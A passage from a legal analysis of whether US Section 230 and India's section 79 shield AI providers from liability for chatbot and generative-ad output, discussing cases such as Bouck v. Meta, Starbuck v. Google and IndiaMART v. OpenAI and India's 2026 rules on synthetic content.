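Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, agree with him. They said that the law does not protect anyone who creates or develops content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". People often quote this, but courts interpret the words that Congress enacted and give little weight to what two members say about them 27 years later. Their reading of the text is persuasive for inventions and mergers. It is less persuasive for a faithful summary, because the same literal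 approach would have denied immunity to many services that courts have protected since *Zeran*.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's remarks about AI in *Gonzalez* get more weight than they should, since they were a premise for a question. He started from subsection (f)(4), the definition of access software, and said that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, which would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" and is not protected. He then said "let's assume that's right" and turned to YouTube's recommendations. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented the remarks as a statement of law. The Supreme Court later disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

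His starting point may help AI providers more than his conclusion helps their opponents. A faithful summary of a web page is a digest in the ordinary sense, and Congress plainly expected protected services to digest content. But (f)(4) only helps define which companies can claim the immunity. Subsection (c)(1) still requires that the information come from somebody else, and a digest meets that requirement only as far as it sticks to its source.

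Eugene Volokh, a law professor who wrote an early study of libel by language models, objected to giving AI providers immunity for accusations their models invent. When a message board is immune, the injured person can at least try to sue whoever wrote the message. Reason quotes him as saying that immunity for an AI provider would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

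Calling the chatbot itself the other information content provider would satisfy the statute's wording only if software were a "person or entity" separate from the company that runs it, and it would leave the victim with a defendant that has no money and cannot appear in court. Volokh's point is about consequences, but it fits the text well, because the phrase "another information content provider" implies that a second provider exists.

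Henderson and colleagues take the most convincing position, which lies between the two camps. They expect that a system that only quotes will usually have immunity, that a plain generative model usually will not, and that retrieval systems will fall in between. For retrieval systems, they foresee a complicated inquiry into how much of the text came from a third party and how much the system generated. But the amount may be the wrong measure, because deleting a single word can make a statement false. It seems better to identify the false element and ask who introduced it. Ryan lists what a court might have to examine, including the training data, tuning, human feedback, the user's instructions and any attempt to get around the safeguards, and concludes that generative systems are unlikely to avoid being content providers in every case.

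Miers has moved much closer to that conclusion. In January 2026, Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told Reason that chatbots generate speech that reflects their developers' editorial choices and do more than "remix" third-party content. On this view, providers are "at least partial 'creators'" and fall outside Section 230. Miers still thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately defeats a company's reasonable precautions. Technology companies have begun to claim Section 230 immunity in court for their own chatbots' output, according to *AR117*, a California Legislature resolution that objects to the practice.

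## What have American courts decided about immunity for generated content?

As of December 2026, no reported American decision has granted or refused Section 230 immunity for a chatbot's own words after full argument on the issue. No appeals court has ruled on generated text. The closest rulings, from federal trial judges in northern California, concern software that helps advertisers write advertisements. Companies sued over chatbots have so far defended themselves mostly on other grounds.

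Most of the rulings came on a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant argues that the case should end even if everything in the complaint is true. A refusal to dismiss therefore means only that the plaintiff can proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Section 230 is also an affirmative defense, so the defendant has to raise it and show that it applies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a plaintiff can defeat an early motion by alleging facts that might undermine the defense. A defendant that leaves Section 230 out of an early motion can usually still plead it in its answer to the complaint.

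| Case | What the software allegedly did | Court and stage | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Shaped and generated scam advertisements | Federal trial court, motion to dismiss | Argued; immunity refused at this stage |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Wrote parts of scam advertisements | Federal trial court, motion to dismiss | Argued; immunity refused at this stage, then the case failed on another ground |
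| *Suddeth v. Meta* (2026) | Spread scam advertisements | Federal trial court, motion to dismiss | Argued; immunity barred most claims |
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated users' content | Federal trial court | Argued; immunity granted |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended dangerous videos to a child | Federal appeals court, after a dismissal | Argued; immunity refused for the recommendations |
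| *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) | Invented accusations in a chatbot's answers | Delaware trial court, motion to dismiss | Not among the grounds of the motion |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Invented a lawsuit in an AI search answer | No reported ruling on immunity | Undecided |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Coached a teenager toward suicide | No reported ruling on immunity | Pleaded in November 2025; undecided |

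### One judge, two stock scams

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg decided two suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over nearly identical frauds. Criminals bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financial figures seemed to offer stock tips. People who clicked landed in a WhatsApp group, where the scammers urged them to buy shares in an obscure Chinese company. The buying pushed up the price, the scammers' accomplices sold, and the shares became nearly worthless.

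The plaintiffs in *Bouck* had bought shares in one of these companies, China Liberal Education Holdings. They alleged that the scammers had used three of Meta's tools for advertisers. Flexible Format picked the images and layout that each viewer would see. Dynamic Creative mixed an advertiser's pictures, text and audio into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text, and it could add a button inviting the viewer to join a WhatsApp group. The scammers had allegedly used these tools to run at least 86 variations of advertisements that impersonated Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the order.

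Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed, applying the material contribution test. The advertisements were unlawful because they contained false statements, and the complaint alleged that Meta's software had generated some of those statements. He cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative that he wanted an advertisement asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced that line and added others, including a promise of steady weekly income "with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a prompt, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

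The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* were advisers and brokers whom the scammers had impersonated. Advertisements for Pheton Holdings used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, with invented quotations. Pheton's shares lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes in July 2025. Suddeth alleged in his complaint that the scammers had made and uploaded the advertisements themselves. He blamed Meta for delivering them with machine-learning systems that maximized their reach, and argued that amplifying a false message amounts to developing it.

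Seeborg held that this was "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and that Section 230 barred most of the claims. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a mother sued the operator of a discussion site over a drug sale that led to her son's death. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy sued a dating app after men he had met on it assaulted him. In both cases, the court treated the features that connected users as tools for other people's communication, which did not become content just because someone used them for a crime.

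The two March cases therefore came out differently because the complaints made different allegations about authorship. Meta had allegedly written some of the lies that deceived the *Bouck* investors, but had only chosen who saw the lies about Suddeth. The scammers in *Suddeth* may well have used Meta's generative tools, since nothing in the order suggests that Meta withheld them, but the complaint did not allege that they did.

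Seeborg gave the *Suddeth* plaintiffs 21 days to amend, and the law firm Finnegan suggested that they could use *Bouck* as a guide. That advice is hard for victims to follow, because a person who finds their face in a scam advertisement sees only the finished product, while the record of who wrote which line is on Meta's servers. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs objected in their complaint that only Meta had the full facts.

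The plaintiffs also argued that their claims for false endorsement and misuse of their likenesses fell within Section 230's exception for intellectual property law. Seeborg rejected this because the Ninth Circuit confines the exception to established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. In that circuit, someone impersonated in a generated advertisement will therefore usually have to show that the platform helped to write the advertisement.

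Judges in California still readily grant the immunity when other people made the harmful material. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a proposed class action alleging that Google advertised its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims, again with leave to amend.

### How much *Bouck* settles

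Seeborg held only that the complaint in *Bouck* raised a factual dispute over whether Meta had contributed materially to the fraud, so he could not yet dismiss the case under Section 230. He did not find that Meta's software had written any of the text the investors read. The Reuters experiment is good evidence of what Advantage+ Creative could do with a journalist's prompt, but it doesn't establish what the tool did for these scammers.

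Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the decision could be read more broadly, to mean that the immunity does not cover anything new a model writes, as opposed to text it copies from its sources or from the user. Seeborg did not have to go that far, because the new language in the Reuters test was fraudulent. If the tool had merely reworded a scammer's own promise of 10 percent a week, the case would have been much more like the Larkfield Roofing example, where the user supplies the whole falsehood and the software improves the prose.

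Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think *Bouck* was wrong on this point. They argue that a generative tool depends on the user's input and works the same way whatever the user intends, and that these features make other advertising tools neutral. This argument is reasonable for rewording but weaker for "our proven system", a product claim that the journalist had not made, because a tool can treat every customer alike and still write something false for one of them.

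The order is weakest where it discusses how advertisements look. Seeborg wrote that an earlier judge had accepted optimizing an advertisement's appearance to drive engagement as enough of a contribution to defeat immunity. But a layout that attracts more clicks does not make a statement more false, and on the same day Seeborg treated Meta's optimization of an advertisement's reach as neutral. Generated text supports the result much better.

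In the earlier case, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over advertisements that used his likeness to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta "drives and ultimately determines" what finished advertisements look like, and that its generative tools adjusted them toward versions the audience would prefer. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the suit because the two sides disagreed about Meta's role, which he called a "quintessential factual disagreement". As in *Bouck*, the final ruling on immunity will depend on the evidence. According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, the case has reached discovery.

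After refusing immunity in *Bouck*, Seeborg considered whether the investors had stated valid claims. He dismissed their contract and discrimination claims but let them proceed with claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud. The last requires actual knowledge of the fraud, which Seeborg thought a jury could infer because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. Meta objected that software did much of the reviewing, but Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not plead ignorance because of it.

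The law professor Tushnet (2026) objected in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that this penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of none. Goldman complained that Seeborg passed quickly over the hard problem of when a machine "knows" something. Both criticisms have force, and the result resembles *Stratton Oakmont*, in which Prodigy's efforts to screen its boards counted against it. But this part of the order is about California fraud law and affects only a company that has already failed to get immunity.

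On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). Congress passed SLUSA because investors were suing under state law to avoid its strict rules for federal securities suits. The act bars most large class actions that use state law to challenge false statements made in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities.

The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false advertisements. As Goldman recounts, Meta responded that they were therefore suing over its own false statements, which had led them to buy shares, and that this made theirs a securities claim. The investors replied that the advertisements had only drawn them into the WhatsApp groups and had not been material to the purchase. Seeborg said that if the statements mattered to the purchase, SLUSA barred the suit, and if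 they did not, the claims failed anyway.

Another judge of the same court followed him on July 17 in *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, two more suits over Chinese penny stocks. The June ruling did not withdraw what Seeborg had said about immunity in March, and other plaintiffs can still cite it. But the ruling removed the opportunity to find out what Meta's tools had written. Goldman notes that the investors could in theory sue under federal securities law but doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead and would be hard to win against Meta.

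*Forrest* is now the case more likely to produce that evidence. Forrest is suing over the use of his own identity and did not buy any shares, so SLUSA should not bar his suit.

### Moderation and recommendation

*Ryan v. X Corp.*, which the Northern District of California decided in December 2024, is the clearest win for a company that uses generative AI, but X used the AI to moderate content. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the court found X did not lose its Section 230 protection by moderating content with generative AI. The court added that no legal authority supported the view that Section 230 does not protect interactive platforms that use AI.

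An AI provider that quoted that remark in defense of a chatbot would be taking it out of context, because *Ryan* did not involve a claim that the model had written something harmful. A moderation system decides what happens to a post that somebody else wrote, which is the kind of decision Congress meant to protect in 1996. It matters little whether an employee, a keyword filter or a language model makes that decision.

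Recommendations are more contentious. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok's algorithm put videos of a choking "challenge" on her ten-year-old daughter's personalized feed and the girl died attempting it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendations.

The Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a First Amendment case the Supreme Court had decided earlier that summer. The justices had said that a platform engages in its own expression when it compiles and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 didn't protect them because it covers only information from another provider. In a footnote, the court said TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos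 if the girl had found the challenge by searching for it.

Other courts have rejected this approach. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, cites *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 to a recommendation algorithm and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. A New York appeals court did the same in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), warning that the opposite rule would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability for other people's posts. These courts seem to have the better reading of the statute. It forbids treating a service as the publisher of someone else's information, and choosing what to carry and where to put it is a large part of what a publisher does. A post is still someone else's information even though the First Amendment also protects the service's choice to carry it and where to put it.

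AI providers may not gain much whichever side prevails. If arranging other people's videos is TikTok's own speech, then a company whose model composes new sentences is surely speaking too. The opposing decisions, *M.P.* and *Patterson*, protected platforms that had passed on users' posts, so they do not establish that a company is immune for sentences no third party wrote.

The disagreement would matter more for a chatbot that only quotes other people. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Larkfield Roofing by quoting a customer's false review. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, the AI provider would have a strong claim to immunity. In the Third Circuit, the firm could argue that selecting that review was the provider's own expression. In response, the provider would point to the footnote in *Anderson*, since the user had asked about the firm.

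### Chatbots and AI search

The most detailed American opinion of 2026 on false accusations by a chatbot does not mention Section 230. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements that Google's AI products had allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had committed rape and stalking, had criminal convictions and had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He said the software had invented all of them, along with the sources it cited. Claims Journal (2026) described the suit as concerning Bard, Google's first chatbot, but Google had folded Bard into Gemini in February 2024, well before the 22 statements.

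In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not shown publication to anyone else, had not shown the required fault, and had not properly pleaded damages. Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on July 24. Google had assumed for the motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and Adams analyzed the case on that assumption, saying she took no position on whether claims of this kind are viable. The ruling therefore decides neither immunity nor the threshold question of whether such output can be a defamatory statement.

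Delaware's standard for a complaint is also unusually low. A plaintiff's success need only be reasonably conceivable, whereas federal courts require a plausible claim. This mattered a great deal because some of Starbuck's best allegations relied on the chatbot's own output. According to him, the output said that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked.

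Adams would not rule out that the software could keep such a count or understand its own design, because a judge must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favor at this stage. The allegations will need much better support later. A model generates statements about itself the same way it generates everything else, so a chatbot's admissions may be as fictitious as the accusations.

Starbuck also offers more conventional evidence of fault. As a public figure, he must prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says Google's legal department received two written notices from him, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the notices, but she thought it possible that they had identified the same falsehoods and reached the right people. Starbuck also alleged that two strangers had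 asked him about things the AI had told them, which helped to show publication. His fear of violent reprisals was enough for damages. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because the record did not establish their wording or who had seen them. That distinguished the case from *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia judge had decided for OpenAI after discovery.

Google can still raise Section 230. To succeed, it would have to identify someone else who provided the accusations, and Starbuck alleges that even the cited sources do not exist. The case is in a Delaware state court, which does not have to follow the Third Circuit on federal law. But Delaware is in that circuit, and Starbuck's lawyers will presumably cite *Anderson* if the issue comes up.

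*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may present the issue more clearly, because it concerns a search engine, the kind of service that courts have protected most consistently. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff at Wolf River, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in Minnesota state court in March 2025.

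The false statements appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, a repost of an article by Volokh, reports that four of the company's officers joined the suit and the case then moved to federal court. The complaint alleges that Google cited many sources for its claims, but that none of the linked sites reported such a lawsuit.

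If that is right, the overview resembles the invented accusation against Larkfield Roofing, except that it includes links. Google would probably rely on *O'Kroley* and the other snippet cases, but in those the search engine had displayed words from an actual page. Google's defense would be considerably stronger if it could find a page that contained the accusation before the overview was generated.

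Baughman, in *Defamation by chatbot*, used the case as an example of plaintiffs testing how Section 230 applies to generative AI. She argues that the law does not protect chatbots, but she does so as an advocate, since she represents Starbuck against Google. TechHelp, an IT company, notes in its blog post *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* that American courts have not yet decided whether the immunity covers defamation written by a search engine's own AI, and names *Wolf River* as a possible test.

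In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT coached their son to take his own life. OpenAI pleaded Section 230 as a defense in a court filing on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's main arguments: ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, and ChatGPT did not cause his death.

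Defendants routinely plead every defense that might apply, because they can lose the ones they omit. The filing therefore shows only that OpenAI wants to keep the Section 230 argument available, and no reported ruling has tested it. The argument would face the usual difficulty over authorship, since Adam Raine wrote the prompts but ChatGPT wrote the replies his parents are suing over. OpenAI would also have to show that the claims treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the family can respond that the claims concern the product's design.

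Many plaintiffs now take that second approach. Quinn Emanuel wrote in April 2026 that courts in chatbot cases had been applying ordinary product liability, negligence and defamation law without discussing Section 230, citing *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as an example. The firm said that the kinds of claims people bring had shifted, but the scope of Section 230 had not changed. That is probably right. Judges generally decide the points that the parties argue, so their silence on Section 230 is not a ruling that chatbots have no immunity.

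OpenAI's reported arguments in another case also concern issues other than immunity. A woman widowed by the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

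Courts may rule on Section 230 sooner in suits over images. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the case as a possible test of the immunity. xAI could argue that its users supplied the photographs and asked for the images. But the original photographs were presumably innocent, and Grok allegedly added the sexual content that made the results unlawful, so the material contribution test seems to favor the teenagers.

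The reported rulings in other Grok cases concern where and when the cases will be heard. A California judge refused to pause a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. But a New York judge refused to delay a separate suit's transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

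An appeals court could take years to decide the question after a trial judge rules, and many cases settle first. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a denial of Section 230 immunity. In that circuit, which includes Silicon Valley, a provider that fails to get a case dismissed on immunity grounds will therefore usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before appeals judges consider its immunity claim.

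## Does India's Section 79 cover a system that generates its answers?

An AI provider has a weaker claim to protection under India's section 79 than under Section 230. Under the material contribution test, an American court can find a service immune if it reworded somebody else's post without making it unlawful. Section 79(2)(b) has no such exception, so a company that selects or modifies the information in a transmission falls outside that clause even if its changes did no harm. No reported Indian decision has applied the clause to a chatbot's answer after a trial, and the best-known ruling on ChatGPT's status under the Act is provisional and comes from a case about missing links.

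### The conditions, one at a time

Suppose Larkfield Roofing did business in Pune, and a chatbot told a customer there that the firm had defrauded elderly homeowners. To rely on section 79, the AI provider would have to be an intermediary for that answer, and the answer would have to be third-party information. The provider would also have to meet clause (a) or (b) of subsection (2) and exercise due diligence under clause (c).

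Clause (a) is for companies that only provide access to a system carrying other people's information, such as a broadband supplier. A chatbot company carries its users' messages, but people use the chatbot to get answers, so the company's function is not limited to access and it would need to qualify under clause (b).

Under clause (b), the provider must not initiate the transmission. The provider should meet this condition for ordinary questions and answers, because the answer is sent in response to the customer's question. Larkfield could object that the answer is a separate transmission, which the provider's server began. But every web server begins sending a page when a browser requests it, and if that counted as initiating, hardly any host would qualify. The provider would have more trouble meeting the condition with a product that sends unprompted messages, such as a morning news summary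 whose timing and subject the provider chose.

The provider must not select the receiver either, and it usually doesn't, because the answer goes to whoever asked. If a user tells an assistant to email the answer to a colleague, the user has selected the receiver.

The defense probably fails the condition that the provider not select or modify the information. A chatbot with retrieval selects which pages to read, which facts to take from them and how to phrase them, while a model answering without retrieval selects every word. The provider's best reply is that software does all this with no employee involved. It could cite *MySpace v. Super Cassettes*, in which the Delhi High Court accepted that a site could automatically change the format of users' uploads and keep its protection. But MySpace's software did not change the songs themselves, whereas a chatbot's software determines the content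 of the answer.

The words "select or modify" cannot be read completely literally, because Parliament listed search engines as intermediaries, and search engines mainly select results. Some Indian judges have dealt with this by asking how active the company was. *Section 79 Safe Harbour and AI Platforms*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates, takes up that test from *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018), a Delhi High Court case about a website selling luxury goods. A chatbot looks very active by this standard. In 2020, however, a two-judge bench of the same court held in a dispute between Amazon and Amway that section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive intermediaries. An AI provider could use the Amazon ruling to argue that being active does not disqualify it, but it would still have to explain why composing an answer is not selecting or modifying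 information.

When a system invents an accusation, the provider might argue that it neither selected nor modified any information, because none existed beforehand. That argument would satisfy the letter of clause (b) but create a worse problem under subsection (1), which covers only third-party information. The Act's near-circular definition of that term leaves a little room for argument, but it is hard to see how the accusation against Larkfield could qualify when nobody outside the company supplied it.

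An AI provider has more control over the due diligence that clause (c) requires. It can publish terms of use, appoint a grievance officer and obey removal orders, just as a social network can. But meeting clause (c) does not excuse a failure under clause (b).

The five versions of the Larkfield accusation would probably come out as follows under the two laws.

| Version | Section 230 | Section 79 |
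|---|---|---|
| Quotation of a customer's false review | Probably immune | Arguable: the system selected the passage, but so does a search engine |
| Faithful summary of the review | Disputed, but probably immune under the material contribution test | Probably unprotected, because the system changed the wording |
| Merger of two accurate pages | Probably not immune | Unprotected: the system selected and combined the facts |
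| Invention | Probably not immune | Unprotected: no third party supplied the accusation |
| A rival's falsehood, polished on request | Strong case for immunity | Uncertain: the system modified the text, but the rival asked it to |

The polished falsehood is the hardest of these cases for an Indian court. The provider has clearly modified the rival's text, and clause (b) has no exception for changes that the sender requested. A judge might well infer one, because otherwise a translation service or spelling checker would lose its protection by translating or correcting text.

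### *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*

IndiaMART, which has run an online marketplace for businesses since 1996, sued OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court in December 2025 because ChatGPT's search feature left out links to its site. According to *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a summary by the law firm JSA, users who asked specifically for products from IndiaMART got the sellers' own web addresses instead. OpenAI explained that IndiaMART was on the US Trade Representative's 2024 list of "notorious markets", which names businesses associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART replied that the list had no legal force in India. It also complained that ChatGPT still linked to DHgate, Pinduoduo, Shopee and Taobao, which were on the same list.

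Storyboard18 reported that Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur heard the case on December 24 and thought IndiaMART had a strong prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound on a first view. He still refused an immediate order because, according to Legal Era's *Calcutta High Court Calls Out Prima Facie Bias in ChatGPT Results*, it would in effect have given IndiaMART its final remedy before OpenAI had been able to respond.

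After hearing OpenAI, Kapur ruled the other way. On May 20, 2026, he dismissed IndiaMART's application for an interim order that would have applied until trial. He reasoned that no contract, statute or constitutional provision obliged OpenAI to display the links, that the law does not generally require one business to promote another, and that IndiaMART's lost traffic was a purely economic loss. He rejected the disparagement claim because OpenAI had published nothing disparaging, and he saw no trademark or copyright violation. He treated OpenAI's reliance on the American list as a business decision that he could not review, and noted that IndiaMART had once blocked ChatGPT from crawling its website.

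A defendant normally claims to be an intermediary to get the safe harbor. In this case the claimant, IndiaMART, wanted ChatGPT treated as an intermediary because intermediaries have duties. It relied on rule 3(1)(n) of the 2021 Rules, which requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, and argued that the rule prohibited ChatGPT from discriminating against IndiaMART. OpenAI answered that it was not an intermediary and that ChatGPT's responses were those of an originator.

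This was a sensible way to win the dispute over links, but it could hurt OpenAI if somebody sues it in India over a false answer and it wants to invoke section 79. In California, OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 immunity in *Raine*. The two statutes use different definitions, so the positions do not strictly contradict each other, but an Indian claimant will surely quote the Calcutta argument.

Kapur leaned toward OpenAI's view. LiveLaw's *No 'Right To Visibility' Exists On Private AI Platforms* (2026) reports that he contrasted search engines, which index and rank existing information, with language models, which synthesize it and write something new. He wrote that ChatGPT "creates and generates or at least in part is instrumental for developing content", and therefore seemed on a first view to be an originator. JSA's summary also quotes him as calling it "an active participant rather than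 a mere intermediary". His wording closely resembles the phrase "in whole or in part" in Section 230's definition of an information content provider, but India's definition of an originator does not contain the words "in part".

He also acknowledged the opposing argument that users provide the prompt and the intent while the company merely provides a resource. *Generative AI*, a commentary on the case by the lawyer Mohapatra, explains that this argument would make the company an intermediary and the user the originator. The Act gives the argument some support because its definition of an originator includes a person who "causes" a message to be generated.

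The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries. Without that exclusion, it would fit almost every online service. A court therefore cannot conclude that OpenAI is an originator merely because ChatGPT generates text. It must first decide whether OpenAI is an intermediary, which depends on whether it handles the text "on behalf of another person".

ChatGPT can resemble a typist or a consultant. A typist taking dictation clearly works on the speaker's behalf. A consultant also works for a client, but few people would call the client the author of the consultant's mistakes. The user is a plausible originator of a letter that ChatGPT has only tidied up. But if a customer asks whether Larkfield is honest and ChatGPT invents a fraud lawsuit against it, treating the customer as the originator would mean that the customer had accused Larkfield of fraud by asking the question.

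Kapur left the issue for trial, calling it a "complicated and vexed" question of law and fact that needed technical, scientific and expert evidence. Several published accounts nevertheless present his provisional view as a final holding:

- JSA's headline has the court declaring that ChatGPT is not an intermediary, although the firm's own conclusion correctly describes the view as provisional.
- Sourav, in *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act*, wrote that the court "has held" that ChatGPT ought to be treated as an originator.
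- SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?* attributes to the court a flat statement that OpenAI is not an intermediary. In the judgment, that statement is part of OpenAI's argument. The same article correctly reports elsewhere that the question awaits trial.

The ruling is provisional, and its reach is limited. IndiaMART complained about an omission, so OpenAI did not need a safe harbor and Kapur did not need to work through section 79(2). His contrast between active participants and passive conduits also resembles the distinction that the Delhi court rejected in the Amazon case, though that ruling does not bind a court in Calcutta. His main point, that ChatGPT writes something new, is much stronger, and evidence at trial about how the system composes its answers seems more likely to support it than to undermine it.

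### Graded liability

Kapur thought the Act was out of date and asked for legislation that would divide liability between AI developers and users according to their control over the system and participation in it. A government committee had made a similar proposal six months earlier. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which administers the Act, set up the committee in July 2025, and the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* came out that November.

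The committee thought the law should clarify how the term "intermediary" applies to systems that generate data from a user's prompt or on their own. It wrote that section 79's protection appeared not to apply to "many types of AI systems that generate or modify content". The hedge is reasonable, because some AI products mostly find and quote other people's pages. The committee recommended amending the Act to specify how AI systems are classified, what their obligations are and how liability arises.

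The committee favored graded liability over a single rule for everybody. A company's responsibility would depend on the function it performed, the risk it could anticipate and the care it took. Suppose a bank builds another company's model into a loan-advice app, and a customer loses money by following the app's false advice. The model's developer and the bank would be liable for different parts of the failure, and the bank would be liable for less if it had tested the app.

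The committee said little about how this would work in a lawsuit. A regulator would enforce most of the obligations the committee listed, such as transparency reports, content removal and complaint procedures. Larkfield would need a rule about who pays for its lost customers, and how much. The committee also noted a central bank panel's call for regulators to tolerate first-time or one-off errors in finance, while emphasizing that the rule of law was paramount. Such tolerance may be sensible when a regulator is deciding on a penalty, but one false accusation can ruin a small firm.

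None of this is binding. The committee did not think India needed a separate AI law yet, and its action plan listed amendments to existing laws as a medium-term step.

### The February 2026 Rules

On February 10, 2026, the ministry changed the due diligence conditions again by amending the 2021 Rules, with effect from February 20. The amendment created a category called "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a guide on a government portal, explains that the category covers sound, images and video created or altered by computer so that they seem authentic. They must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing.

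The definition does not cover generated text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) points out, although intermediaries' older duties still apply to unlawful text. A chatbot's written accusation against Larkfield would therefore not count as synthetic information, but a realistic fake video of the owner pocketing a deposit would. The ministry also excluded routine editing, good-faith preparation of documents, and accessibility work such as translation, as long as they do not distort the material or create false records.

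An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must now take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making unlawful content with it. The Rules specifically mention:

- child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other obscene or sexually explicit content;
- false documents and electronic records;
- content about explosives, arms or ammunition;
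- deceptive depictions of real people or events.

Lawful synthetic content needs a clear label and, where feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the system used to make it. The intermediary must not let users remove either. The ministry's October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the ministry dropped that requirement. Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must also warn users that the company may have to reveal a user's identity to the victim of unlawful content. The large social media services that already had heavier duties under the 2021 Rules must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content before publishing it.

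The ministry shortened the time limits for responding to orders and complaints as well.

| What the intermediary receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
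| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

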